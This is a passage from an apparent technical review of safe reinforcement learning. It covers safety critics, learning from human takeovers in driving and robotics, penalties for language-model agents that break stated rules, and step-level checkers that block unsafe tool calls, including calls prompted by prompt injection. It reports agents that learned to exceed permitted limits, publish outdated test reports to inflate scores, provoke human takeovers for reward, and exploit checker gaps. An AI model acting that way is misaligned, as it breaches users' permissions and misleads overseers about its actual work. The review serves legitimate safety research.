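Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four Safety Gym navigation tasks and four tasks in which a robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. They counted any cost above a budget of 25 as a violation. They compared MICE with a PID Lagrangian method, CUP (which alternates between improving reward and correcting the policy to meet the constraint), and Sauté and Simmer, two methods designed for zero violations. MICE's estimates were much closer to the true costs. In the navigation tasks, it had fewer violations than the other methods, with similar or better reward. In the speed-limit tasks, it stayed within budget throughout training, as Sauté and Simmer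 did, but earned more reward. The main comparisons are learning curves over six runs, so there is no single figure for the size of the improvement.

Their bound on the cost of an updated policy is lower than CPO's by the expected total of the added cost, but it still contains the term with (1 − γ)² in the denominator that makes Bharadhwaj and colleagues' bound loose.

### When early failures make an agent too timid

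In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite error, arguing that penalties early in training can have a lasting effect and leave an agent too cautious to find good behaviour. They demonstrated this in a grid world where an agent has to cross an island without stepping into water. After some early failures, a deep Q-network gave low values to every state, and the agent moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start and rarely reached the goal. When Mani and colleagues also gave the network the distance to the nearest water, it learned to distinguish risky cells from safe ones, and the agent found the goal.

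The two diagnoses are compatible. Gao and colleagues measured cost estimates in algorithms that try to minimise cost, while the grid world shows reward estimates in an agent that receives a penalty for failing. A critic could also underestimate danger in some states and overestimate it in others. Adding caution everywhere would make the overestimates worse. Gao and colleagues likewise want overestimates only near known hazards.

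A real agent can rarely measure its distance from danger, so Mani and colleagues trained a "steps-to-cost" model to predict it. At the end of each episode, the trainer labels every state with the number of steps until the next unsafe one. If the agent reached an unsafe state at step 100, for example, the state at step 97 gets the label 3. States in a safe episode get the maximum label. The model predicts a probability for each range of distances, and the policy receives these probabilities as extra input. The policy has to learn how to use them, because they do not block actions or change the reward.

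Mani and colleagues added this input to four safe learning algorithms and tested each with and without it, over five runs. The table shows the results for a simulated hand that has to turn a pen without dropping it.

| Algorithm | Drops, original | Drops, with safety input | Return, original | Return, with safety input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPO | 6,667 | 4,797 | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| TRPO with PID controller | 6,629 | 5,311 | 4,809 | 5,963 |
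| Sauté | 9,100 | 6,316 | 3,831 | 4,094 |
| CRPO | 5,752 | 4,626 | 7,893 | 8,800 |

The number of pen drops during training fell by 20% to 31%, but every version still dropped the pen thousands of times. In a driving task, the extra input raised CPO's success rate from 9% to 47% and cut its total cost by 26%. CRPO's success rate rose from 22% to 53%, but its total cost fell by only 3%.

In a Safety Gym navigation task, CPO's return rose from 6.25 to 11.63, but its unsafe steps fell only from 1.61 to 1.49 per 100, or about 7%. The paper also gives this reduction as 19.67%, which matches the drop in unsafe steps above the budget of 1 per 100. In these tasks, the input improved performance more than safety.

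On two Safety Gym tasks, the steps-to-cost input also improved the sample efficiency of conservative safety critics and CVPO, which both use a replay buffer. Conservative safety critics satisfied the cost constraint better than CVPO but learned the tasks less well.

Giving CPO predicted distances as input helped, especially when the model predicting them trained on data from many past policies instead of only the current one. Giving it a single number for the current policy's risk, like a safety critic's output, did not help, probably because CPO already estimates future cost. A model trained on a button-pressing task also made learning faster in a separate navigation task. Training a new model on the navigation task gave better final results, but fine-tuning the old one did about as well and satisfied the constraint sooner.

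The model looks only a limited number of steps ahead. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long single track that leads to an unsafe state. An agent at the start of the track can no longer avoid that state, but the model would rate the agent's position as safe because the unsafe state is still too many steps away.

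## Human takeover in driving: a flag that comes with a demonstration (2022 to 2025)

When a person takes over the controls, the takeover flags the agent's action as wrong, and the person's driving shows an alternative. A safety critic can learn that an action is risky, but not which action would have been better. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduced HACO, a method that learns from these takeovers. Its simulated car collided with vehicles or obstacles about 30 times during training, while agents that learned by ordinary trial and error did so thousands of times.

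The car drives in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates road layouts and fills them with traffic, cones and warning triangles. The agent sets the steering and acceleration based on the car's speed and position, directions to the destination and 240 distance measurements. A person watches with hands on a steering wheel and presses a paddle to take over when the car is heading into danger. The agent never receives the simulator's reward or collision count, so it learns what good driving is only from the person.

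### Learning to drive without a reward

At each step, the agent proposes an action aₙ. If the person does nothing, the car carries it out. During a takeover, the car carries out the person's action aₕ instead, and the trainer stores both actions. In Saunders and colleagues' work, overseers also replaced blocked actions, but the agents did not learn from the replacements.

The trainer looks for the policy π that maximises the average of

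Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s) − Q_int(s, a).

Q is the proxy value function, which stands in for the missing reward. Its network minimises

I · [Q(s, aₙ) − Q(s, aₕ)] + [Q(s, â) − y]², where y = γ[Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)].

Here I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise, â is the action the car carried out, and a′ is an action the agent's policy would choose in the next state. The first part lowers the value of the rejected action and raises the value of the person's action. The second part is an ordinary value update without the reward, and it spreads these values back to earlier states.

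The middle term of the objective, −α log π(a | s), rewards a policy for spreading its choices over many actions. Li and colleagues included it because an agent that explores too little rarely reaches the states the person prefers, so the high values of those states cannot propagate to others.

The last term, Q_int, predicts the future cost of takeovers. The cost of a single takeover depends on how far the agent's action pointed away from the person's:

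C = 1 − (aₙ · aₕ)/(‖aₙ‖ ‖aₕ‖).

Each action is a pair (steering, acceleration). For example, a person takes over and brakes with (0.1, −0.9). If the agent's proposed action was to speed up with (0.1, 0.8), the cost is 1.97, close to the maximum of 2. If the agent was already braking with (0.1, −0.4), the cost is only 0.01. The trainer applies this cost only to the first step of a takeover. Q_int then estimates the sum of expected future costs, using the same kind of update as a safety critic.

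The formula compares only the direction of the two actions. If the agent brakes with (0, −0.1) when the person brakes with (0, −0.9), the intervention cost is zero, even if the agent would have hit the car in front. The proxy value is still higher for the person's harder braking, so the agent can learn to brake harder, but the intervention cost does not help it do so.

### Fewer collisions because of fewer steps

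Li and colleagues trained HACO on 50 road scenes and tested it on 50 others with no human at the wheel. They compared it with agents that received the simulator's reward and collision costs.

| Method | Training steps | Collisions in training | Collisions per 1,000 steps | Collisions per test episode | Test success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
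| SAC with a collision penalty | 1 million | 2,760 | 2.8 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1 million | 1,840 | 1.8 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| CPO | 1 million | 4,360 | 4.4 | 1.71 | 0.21 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | 11,640 | 11.6 | 1.18 | 0.51 |

HACO had 92 times fewer collisions than SAC with a penalty, which reached about the same success rate. But HACO also took 33 times fewer steps, so most of the reduction came from sample efficiency. Its collision rate per step was only 2.75 times lower, and at that rate it would have had about 1,000 collisions in a million steps. The total is still the relevant measure if every collision does damage.

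The rates also average over different stages of learning. SAC's rate includes hundreds of thousands of steps by an agent that could already drive fairly well, so comparing only the first 30,000 steps would probably favour HACO more.

The person drove for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps, or 28%. Training took about 50 minutes, so the person drove for roughly 14 minutes and watched for 36. An agent trained simply to copy 36,000 steps of expert driving did far worse. It reached its destination 1% of the time, probably because the expert seldom got into the situations that a beginner's mistakes lead to.

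With a person supervising, the car was about as safe as a person driving alone. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, recorded 39 collisions when a person drove for 30,000 steps in the same simulator. They also give a simple limit on how often unwanted actions can occur during training:

violations per step ≤ κ + εψ,

where κ is the chance that the agent makes a dangerous move and the person fails to step in, ε is the chance that the person makes a dangerous move while driving, and ψ is the share of steps that the person drives. Training can therefore be only as safe as the person is attentive and skilled.

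Human takeover protects the agent only while a person is supervising it. In test episodes, the trained HACO agent averaged 0.79 collisions, compared with 0.16 for the human expert.

HACO also worked with images. In CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, it trained for 8,000 steps, or about ten minutes, and then succeeded in 35% of test episodes in an unfamiliar town. PPO needed 500,000 steps to reach the same rate and had seven times as many collisions in the tests.

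### Flags that arrive late

Li and colleagues also tested HACO with parts changed or removed.

| Version | Test return | Collisions per test episode | Test success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full HACO | 349 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Fewer, longer takeovers | 220 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Constant cost of 1 per takeover | 23 | 0.42 | 0 |
| No intervention cost | 85 | 1.07 | 0 |

With a constant cost, the agent learned to stay where it started. Li and colleagues attribute this to the delay between a mistake and the person's response. The simulation runs at about ten steps per second, so a person who reacts in half a second takes control about five steps late. Suppose the agent accelerates towards a parked car at step 100 and starts to brake at step 104, and the person takes over at step 105. A constant cost penalises the agent for braking, even though braking was correct, while the cost based on direction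 is close to zero because the person is braking too.

The motionless agent also had the fewest collisions of any version. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of delay, because switching to a constant cost may have changed the penalty's average size as well as its timing.

The cosine formula avoids punishing a correct action, but it does not find the earlier mistake. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) studied this problem in agents that learn by imitation, in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*. Their human experts sometimes intervened late without being told to, either because they failed to react in time or because they saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the agent would recover. Zhu and colleagues expect delays to grow as the agent improves and the person trusts it more.

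If a robot drifts off its path and the person takes over only just before it hits a tree, the robot learns how to avoid trees at the last moment but not how to stay on the path. Zhu and colleagues found that agents learned less from delayed takeovers than from prompt ones.

Their remedy is to learn a cost c(s, a) for every step from comparisons between stretches of driving. A stretch that ended in a takeover should have a higher total cost than one that did not, provided that the person was at least as tolerant of errors during the first. If the costs add up to S₁ and S₂, the model's probability that the first stretch was worse is

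exp(S₁)/(exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)).

With totals of 3 and 1, the probability is 88%. Training raises this probability for pairs where the first stretch did end in a takeover. Actions that appear often before takeovers and rarely elsewhere get high costs, even if the person reacted much later. The comparisons alone did not constrain the costs enough, so Zhu and colleagues also trained the model on expert actions with added noise, where the cost should equal the size of the noise. In simulated driving and a humanoid task, the method reduced crashes without lowering performance, but it requires the person to estimate afterwards how late each takeover was.

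A takeover may also come too late to prevent a crash. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) used a program with full access to the simulator as the expert. When they simulated the car following the expert's plan from moments shortly before a collision, it still crashed in a non-negligible fraction of cases. But taking over too early keeps the agent from experiencing the dangerous situations it needs to learn about. Their system predicts a few moments ahead to find the point where braking is no longer enough to avoid a collision but another manoeuvre still is.

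### Relying on rescue

Without the intervention cost, the HACO agent drove straight towards the edge of the road. During training, a person then took over, and the person's actions received high proxy values. In tests nobody took over, and the car left the road.

An agent trained with HACO can gain by provoking takeovers, because takeovers are the source of the high values. HACO's update records the action the car carried out and looks ahead using the agent's own policy, as the virtual Sarsa algorithm does. Langlois and Everitt proved that virtual Sarsa is indifferent to interventions, but their proof assumes a reward that does not depend on the overseer, so it does not cover HACO.

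Peng, Mo and colleagues considered a simpler design that gives the agent a reward of +1 for each step that the person drives. With γ = 0.99, a permanent takeover would give a discounted return of 100, while driving well without help would give 0. In a preliminary experiment, the agent learned only to misbehave constantly so that the person would stay in control.

They note that the trainer cannot balance this with a reward of −1 for the rejected action, because the car never carried it out and nobody knows what state it would have led to. Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing the rejected action with what happened after the person's correction.

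Peng, Mo and colleagues' own method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), assigns the values directly. Its loss during a takeover is

[Q(s, aₕ) − 1]² + [Q(s, aₙ) + 1]²,

which pulls the person's action towards +1 and the agent's towards −1. In HACO's loss, nothing stops the value of a rejected action from falling indefinitely, because the car never carries it out in that state and it therefore has no target. PVP has no separate intervention cost, yet its agents learned to drive unaided. An explicit cost is thus one way to prevent reliance on rescue, but not the only one.

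PVP also draws half of each training batch from takeovers, much as intrinsic fear does with danger states. Without this balance, the agent can forget what the person showed it, such as how to start moving at the beginning of an episode.

### How much depends on the person

The main HACO result comes from three training runs with one person in each, and most of the tests with parts of the method removed were single runs. A later experiment suggests that the result may not be robust. When Peng, Mo and colleagues ran HACO with a keyboard instead of a steering wheel, it had 130 collisions in 40,000 steps and a test success rate of 0.14, even though the person drove 48% of the time. PVP had 77 collisions and a success rate of 0.86, with the person driving 37% of the time. This comparison also used a single HACO run.

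Part of the difference may come from how hard each agent is to supervise. HACO picks its actions at random from a learned distribution, which makes the car jitter, while PVP always takes the action it rates highest. When five students rated the methods from 1 to 5, with higher scores for less stress, HACO averaged 2.3 and PVP 4.7. The strain of supervising also affects safety, because a tired supervisor is more likely to react late.

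Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, ran HACO with a different driver and a steering wheel. They report 30 collisions, a success rate of 0.83 and 8,369 steps of human driving, which are almost the same as the original results. They also tested their own extension of HACO with a constant cost and with no intervention cost, and saw the same two failures, a car that stayed still and a car that drove at the boundary. But some of their figures match the HACO paper's exactly, including every CPO result that appears in both papers, so the study may not be a fully independent replication.

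HACO's agents also drive slowly and give way too often. Li and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations, because people usually slow a car down when they rescue it from danger. Slow driving may explain why HACO's average return was lower than that of SAC with a penalty (349 compared with 387) at the same success rate, since the return includes a bonus for speed. In an episode that Huang and colleagues plotted, the HACO car stopped three times. Their extension of HACO penalizes disturbing the traffic behind, and its car stopped once, to give way at a roundabout.

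None of these experiments separates the value of the flag from the value of the demonstration. The closest comparison is with Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which copies the person's actions during takeovers but doesn't discourage the actions the person rejected. IWR had a success rate of 0.64 in Li and colleagues' experiments. But it also doesn't use the agent's own driving, so either difference could explain the gap between 0.64 and 0.83. A clean test would give one agent only the flags and another only the demonstrations, and keep everything else the same.

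### From the simulator to robots and roads

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) applied a version of PVP to a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot. It added a term that makes the policy imitate the person's actions directly. Each robot trained from scratch for 2,000 steps, which took about 7 minutes of supervision and less than 15 minutes in total.

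In one task, the delivery robot had to travel along a corridor using only camera and depth images. The table compares it with a robot that learned by copying about 2,000 steps of human driving. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials, and a trial failed if the robot hit something or got stuck.

| Situation | Copying a person | Learning from takeovers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty corridor | 0.25 | 1.00 |
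| Fixed obstacles | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| A person walking nearby | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| A person suddenly stepping in front | 0.60 | 1.00 |

In a second task, the robots followed a walking person. The four-legged robot succeeded in every trial, including sharp turns it had never seen in training, where the copying robot always failed. These are large gains for a few minutes of work, but 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%. The robot also failed 2 of the 20 trials with a person walking nearby, which would be far too many outside a laboratory. The paper shows that the method learns quickly, but it doesn't show how safely, because it gives no count of takeovers or collisions during the real-world training.

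Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained a vehicle on campus roads in China, among real pedestrians, bicycles and cars. Their method, H-DSAC, combines PVP with a value network that predicts a range of outcomes instead of a single number. In MetaDrive, H-DSAC had 32 collisions in 50,000 steps, with a person driving for 14,800 of them, and its test success rate was 0.83. This was a small improvement over PVP, which had 34 collisions and a success rate of 0.80. A person driving alone for 50,000 steps had 23 collisions.

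The real vehicle trained for 100,000 steps at ten steps per second, or about 2.8 hours, though the paper reports about two. For the first 10,000 steps the vehicle moved almost at random and the driver took over frequently. Over the next 30,000 it learned to drive straight, but at an unsteady speed. Takeovers rose again at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and then declined. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete the route without help.

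The trained policy later completed the training route in a test and handled an obstacle, a stationary vehicle and a busy intersection on a second route. Li, Wang and colleagues report no success rate over repeated trials and show the takeover rate only as a curve. The experiment shows that a policy can learn on real roads in an afternoon with a driver ready to intervene, but it does not establish how often the vehicle would need a human to take over once the driver stops watching.

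## Language-model agents trained with a penalty for breaking stated rules (2026)

A language-model agent acts by writing tool calls, which are commands that software carries out, such as sending an email or running a program. Its state is the text so far, including the user's instructions and the results of earlier calls. The agent explores by choosing its words partly at random, so repeated attempts at the same task can involve different actions. Many of the hazards are breaches of permission. For example, the same extra request to a paid service is a breach only if the user has not allowed it.

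Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained agents on simulated office tasks where breaking a stated rule earns more reward than following it. The paper tested whether a penalty would stop the agents from learning to break the rule. The hazard signal is a single flag at the end of each run, which is 1 if the agent broke any rule, and each such run counts as one violation.

### Tasks in which a breach pays

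In the API task, the agent has to complete computing jobs before a deadline, either on a local machine or by sending requests to an external service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the tools accept more. The reward measures the work completed, which the agent can increase by exceeding the limit. The Allocation task is similar, with a spending limit over several periods. In the Validation task, the agent repairs software and publishes a test report. The reward depends on the report, so the agent can raise its score by publishing an outdated one while the repairs remain unfinished.

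Shen verified that the agent can complete every task within the rules by running a reference solution that uses the agent's own tools. Shen also verified that some run that breaks the rules earns more reward than every run that follows them. To do this, Shen calculated an upper bound on the reward available within the rules, then ran a rule-breaking solution that exceeded it. For example, if the bound is 0.8 and the rule-breaking run earns 0.95, the reward must conflict with the rules, even if nobody knows the best permitted run.

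The check covers the whole history of a run because the final state can look fine after a breach. If the allowance is 10 requests and the agent sends 6 from one account and 5 from another, the total of 11 is a breach, although neither account went over 10. Publishing an outdated report is also a breach, even if the agent updates it later.

### How large the penalty must be

Let V_c be the highest reward available within the rules, and V_s the highest reward for a run that breaks them. A penalty λ for any breach leaves V_c unchanged and lowers V_s to V_s − λ. The best run overall therefore follows the rules when V_c > V_s − λ, or

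λ > V_s − V_c.

The penalty must exceed the extra reward from the best breach. If following the rules earns 0.70 (V_c) and the best breach earns 0.95 (V_s), the penalty must be more than 0.25. With a penalty of 0.2, the breach still earns 0.75, which is more than following the rules earns. With a penalty of 1, which Shen used throughout, the breach earns −0.05. The rewards Shen reports lie between 0 and 1, so a penalty of 1 is enough on that scale unless following the rules earns 0 and breaking them earns 1.

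Shen trained the agents with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several attempts at the same task instead of using a value network. GRPO makes everything the agent wrote in the above-average attempts more likely. Suppose seven of eight attempts follow the rules and earn 0.70 each, and one breaks them and earns 0.95. The average is 0.73, so the breach scores 0.22 above average and training reinforces it. With a penalty of 1, the average drops to 0.61 and the breach scores 0.66 below it.

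The condition identifies the best run, but training may not reach it. In Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiments, when actions were not blocked, catastrophes continued even with penalties larger than any possible gain. The condition also applies only if every breach triggers the penalty. If an action does harm only with probability p, the average penalty is pλ, so λ must exceed (V_s − V_c)/p. With an advantage of 0.25 and a 10% chance of harm, the penalty must exceed 2.5.

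*TAP* (2026) describes agents that can either act on a request directly or check first. Acting directly is risky in only about 10% of episodes, and it had a higher average reward than checking first on all three benchmarks. During GRPO training, the agents checked less and became less safe.

Shen could calculate the advantage of breaking a rule because the tasks were designed for that calculation. In most real work nobody knows that advantage, which was Ray and colleagues' objection to fixed penalties. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) instead trained a medical agent with a Lagrangian version of GRPO, which adjusts the penalty weight automatically. The agent was safer than one trained with ordinary GRPO, but it still missed 82.1% of the referrals it should have made.

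### What the agents learned

Shen trained two versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, one on the task reward alone and the other with the penalty added. Both versions' instructions included the rules. The table compares them on 24 API tasks, with two attempts per task at a low request limit ("restricted") and two at a higher one ("expanded"). Safe completion means reaching the task's minimum goal without a breach, and work is scored from 0 to 1.

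| | Before training | Reward only | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe completion, restricted | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Runs with any breach, restricted | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Runs with a profitable breach, restricted | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Work done, restricted | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, expanded | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

A profitable breach is one that earns more than any run within the rules could. All three versions reached the minimum goal in every restricted attempt, so the differences in safe completion come entirely from breaches. When the limit was higher, the agent trained with the penalty used the extra requests in 94% of attempts and did almost as much work as the reward-only agent, so the penalty did not simply make it more cautious. Each column describes a single trained model, so the table does not show how much results would vary if Shen repeated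 the training.

Reward-only training taught agents to break rules even when most of the training tasks gave them no reason to. One experiment used 256 tasks with eight attempts each, and in a quarter of the tasks, about 64, the reward conflicted with a stated rule. After 128 updates, the agent committed profitable breaches in 97.9% of restricted API attempts and 83.3% of restricted Allocation attempts. The same agent completed all the API work when it had full permission, so a tester who measured only completed work would have seen only improvement.

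In the Validation task, the number of restricted runs with a breach rose from 1 of 48 to all 48. The agent's reported scores approached the maximum while its actual repair work, measured with full permission, fell from 0.93 to 0.21.

The penalty was much less effective when added after an agent had already learned to break the rules. Shen continued training one such agent with and without the penalty. With it, 34 of 48 restricted API attempts contained a breach, compared with 44 of 48 without it. This may be partly because GRPO scores attempts by comparing them within a group. If an agent breaches in 97.9% of attempts, all eight attempts in a group will contain a breach about 84% of the time. The penalty then lowers every score equally and has no effect on the update. Shen did not test this explanation.

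Like intrinsic fear, the penalty comes too late to prevent the breach that triggers it. Shen measured breaches in test runs but gives no total for training, so the study does not show how many the agent committed while learning to avoid them.

### New tasks and new rules

Shen also tested the agents, which had trained only on API and Allocation tasks, on processing data and releasing a finished product while the rules changed. After a report had passed, the owner revised the validation rule, and a later review changed the terms of approval. The product was still correct, but the agent needed a new report and a new approval before publishing. In a harder version, permission to use an outside vendor was also withdrawn and later restored with different limits. Each version had 32 tasks, with two attempts at each.

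| Safe completion | Before training | Reward only | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changing rules for reports and approvals | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| The same, with changing vendor permission | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |

Every agent did all the work in both versions. The agent trained with the penalty had therefore learned something more general than counting requests, but it still broke a rule in 28 of 64 attempts on the harder tasks. Its safety also depended on the task's wording. When Shen rewrote the simpler version for other settings without changing the underlying task, the agent completed 88% of attempts safely in the warehouse setting and 46% in the public-services setting.

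Protection was weaker between less similar kinds of task, where the penalty mostly prevented training from making the agent worse. Agents trained only on Validation attempted new Allocation tasks. The penalty-trained agent committed a breach in 39 of 62 restricted attempts, the same number as before training, compared with 46 for the reward-only agent. The penalty-trained agent's profitable breaches fell slightly, from 20 before training to 17.

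### A flag on the run or on the action

Shen's flag does not identify which action broke the rule, although a model can try to infer this from many labelled runs. GRPO lowers the probability of everything the agent wrote in a penalised run, including the harmless steps. The penalty is also the same for one breach as for five, so an agent that has already broken a rule has no reason to avoid doing so again.

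A graded score for the whole run removes the second problem. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules in temporal logic, like the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, and give each rule a weight. The score is

1 − (total weight of broken rules)/(total weight of all rules).

If three rules have weights of 2, 1 and 1, breaking one of the lighter ones gives a score of 0.75 and breaking both gives 0.5. Using this score as the main part of the GRPO reward raised compliance by 17.5 percentage points and correct answers by 38 on procedures that the agent had not trained on. The tools did only harmless arithmetic. Separate tests, without training, used the same rules to block tool calls before execution. Blocking a call with a warning improved compliance for five of seven models, while a stricter setting that ended the run after repeated violations was the worst option for four of them.

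Three other projects use a model instead of written rules to score each completed run as a whole, and they train the agent on that score. *RUBAS* (2026) scores the choice of tools, the details of each call, the final response and helpfulness. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) turns a safety model's verdict on the run into a reward. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), the judge model receives every tool call and can lower a run's score for an unsafe step even if the final answer looks acceptable.

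*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) is the clearest example of a safety reward on each step. During training, the trainer checks every action against a fixed set of rules. If the action breaks a rule, the trainer penalizes only the words of that action, and if it fulfils a requirement, such as checking a precondition, the trainer gives a small credit. A separate reward depends on whether the agent completes the task.

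One test used TerminalBench, where agents type commands into a real computer system inside an isolated container. Over five training runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, agents averaged 0.66 violations per episode with the penalty and 3.71 with the task reward alone. The agent with the penalty also took more productive actions, about 13 per episode compared with 4. But both agents rarely solved a task (9.7% and 12.2% of the time), so this test provides little evidence about how much the penalty reduces performance. On simpler administration and customer-service tasks, the full method kept success high and brought violations close to zero.

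A penalty can also help GRPO learn from failures. Suppose four attempts at a task all fail and earn 0, but only one of them deletes files it should have kept. The task reward alone provides no learning signal because all four scores are equal. With a penalty of 0.4, the destructive attempt scores 0.3 below the average and the others score 0.1 above it. Flagging the whole run would produce the same scores, but flagging the action also directs the update to the command that deleted the files.

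When Li and Shi removed the task reward and kept the penalty, success fell to zero in every training run, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. They call this the inaction trap. For a similar reason, HACO's car stayed where it started when every takeover carried the same penalty. Li and Shi advise penalising specific forbidden actions, never a lack of progress, and keeping the task reward as the main incentive. They also suggest rewarding the permitted alternative and showing the agent a few examples of it early in training, so that it has something to do instead.

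*SafeSearch* (2025) applies the same idea to search agents, with a small reward for the safety of each query alongside a reward for the final answer. In one example, an agent trained without the query reward made an unsafe search and gave a harmful answer, while the agent trained with it did neither.

In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) tested more directly whether it helps to know which action was wrong. The agents handled banking, travel and office tasks while reading text that contained hostile instructions, an attack called prompt injection. A program compiled from a written policy marked each forbidden tool call. Yu then trained each agent on pairs of its own runs, one to imitate and one to avoid. The text of the run to avoid ended just after the forbidden call.

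This reduced the share of test runs with a violation from 37.2% to 10.3%. When the runs to avoid were instead failures without a violation, the share was 31.9%, so most of the gain came from the policy's verdicts. Yu also tried cutting the violating runs at a random point instead of at the forbidden call. The share was then 16.9%, compared with 9.2% for the matching version cut at the call. Each figure comes from one training run and the confidence interval for the difference reaches zero, so the benefit of marking the exact action is plausible but unproven.

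The training also had a serious side effect. In the travel tasks that required the agent to change something, such as a booking, its completion rate fell from 64.3% to zero. Similarly, the Craftax agents learned not to descend and then failed to descend when they were on a staircase. Yu concludes that the agent learns most from the verdicts when it meets a guarded action in both permitted and forbidden situations. Yu also recommends keeping the rule checker on after training, when it had to intervene in 8.8% of runs instead of 39.2%.

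In small, simple worlds, one warning for the whole episode may be enough. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) had a model write its own safety rules after seeing yes-or-no warnings, without retraining it. One warning per episode led to the same final results as warnings on individual steps, though sometimes a round later. Those worlds had short episodes and few possible causes of danger, whereas an office task can involve dozens of tool calls.

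### Step-level checkers

A step-level checker judges each proposed tool call before it runs, so it can prevent a breach. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a checker called TS-Guard on 2,193 steps from recorded agent runs, labelled safe, doubtful or unsafe. For each step, TS-Guard judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack, and whether the call is safe. Its training reward is 1 minus one third for each wrong answer.

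On 1,220 test steps from AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Yu also used, TS-Guard caught 89.5% of unsafe steps and classified 91.7% of all steps correctly. These rates correspond to missing 37 of the 352 unsafe steps and wrongly flagging 64 of the 868 safe ones.

When TS-Guard flags a call, the agent receives its explanation and can choose another action. With GPT-4o as the agent, this cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 56.2% to 1.2% and raised the completion of legitimate tasks from 26.9% to 42.8%. Ending the run at the first alarm stopped slightly more attacks but reduced completion to 20.8%. In a test with a different agent, attacks succeeded 86.5% of the time without TS-Guard, 26.0% when the agent received only a safety rating and 7.0% when it received the full explanation.

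In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) address when to intervene. They labelled three moments in each unsafe run: the first visible sign of risk, the step that breaks the rule, and the last step at which stopping still prevents the harm. The checker can let the agent continue, ask the user a question or stop the action, and its training reward depends on when it does so.

| Moment | Continue | Ask | Stop |
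| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any sign of risk | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| After the first sign, before the breach | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the breach, if harm is still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the breach and the last chance | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The trainer compares different responses to the same step, so a missed hazard later in the run does not lower the score of an earlier correct decision. Safe steps and steps that need intervention have equal total weight, because otherwise the many routine steps would dominate training. The checker also learns from rules that it writes about its own false alarms. *StepGuard* (2026) handles the same imbalance by giving more weight to whichever group, safe or unsafe, the checker currently judges less accurately.

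Gu and colleagues tested the checkers on 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks.

| Checker | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs left uninterrupted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| TS-Guard | 39.4% | 75.8% |

Even the larger version of StepSafe stopped more than a fifth of unsafe runs too late or not at all, and it interrupted a quarter of safe ones. TS-Guard did much worse here than in its own evaluation, partly because a single false alarm anywhere in a long run counts against it. A checker with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm at each safe step would interrupt about a third of safe 20-step runs.

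Neither ToolSafe nor StepSafe used its checker while training an agent. Mou and colleagues trained the ToolSafe checker separately and added it to finished agents, and they suggest joint training as future work. Gu and colleagues trained and tested the StepSafe checker on recordings, where the agent could not respond to an intervention. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI reported that it monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

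Using such a checker during training would be a harder test than either study attempted. In Road Runner, some deaths raised the agent's score, and the agent learned to repeat the ones the Blocker missed. Shen's reward-only agents also became more likely to repeat any breach that earned reward. A checker that is accurate on recorded runs may therefore become less accurate once an agent is learning from the rewards that follow the checker's mistakes.

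## Learned and supplied safety information compared

Each of these eight methods needs someone to supply part of the safety information and leaves a model to learn the rest.

| Method | Source of the signal | Timing | Where it enters learning | Needed in advance | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intrinsic fear (2016) | A catastrophe detector | After the harm | Penalty in the Q-learning target, set by a learned danger predictor | A way to recognise a catastrophe once it has happened | A limit on lost reward, none on catastrophes |
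| Human intervention (2017) | A person, later a Blocker | Before the action | Executed action and reward | A person who spots danger in time, and a safe substitute action | None |
| Safety layer (2018) | Sensors with fixed limits | Before the action | Executed action | The measurements, their limits and logged data | None, because the model is learned |
| DQN-F (2019) | A safeguard that rejects commands | After the proposal, before any harm | Loss of the Q-network | A safeguard that already works | None |
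| Constrained methods in Safety Gym (2019) | The simulator's cost | After the harm | Constraint | A cost function and a budget | For CPO, average cost within budget if its estimates are exact |
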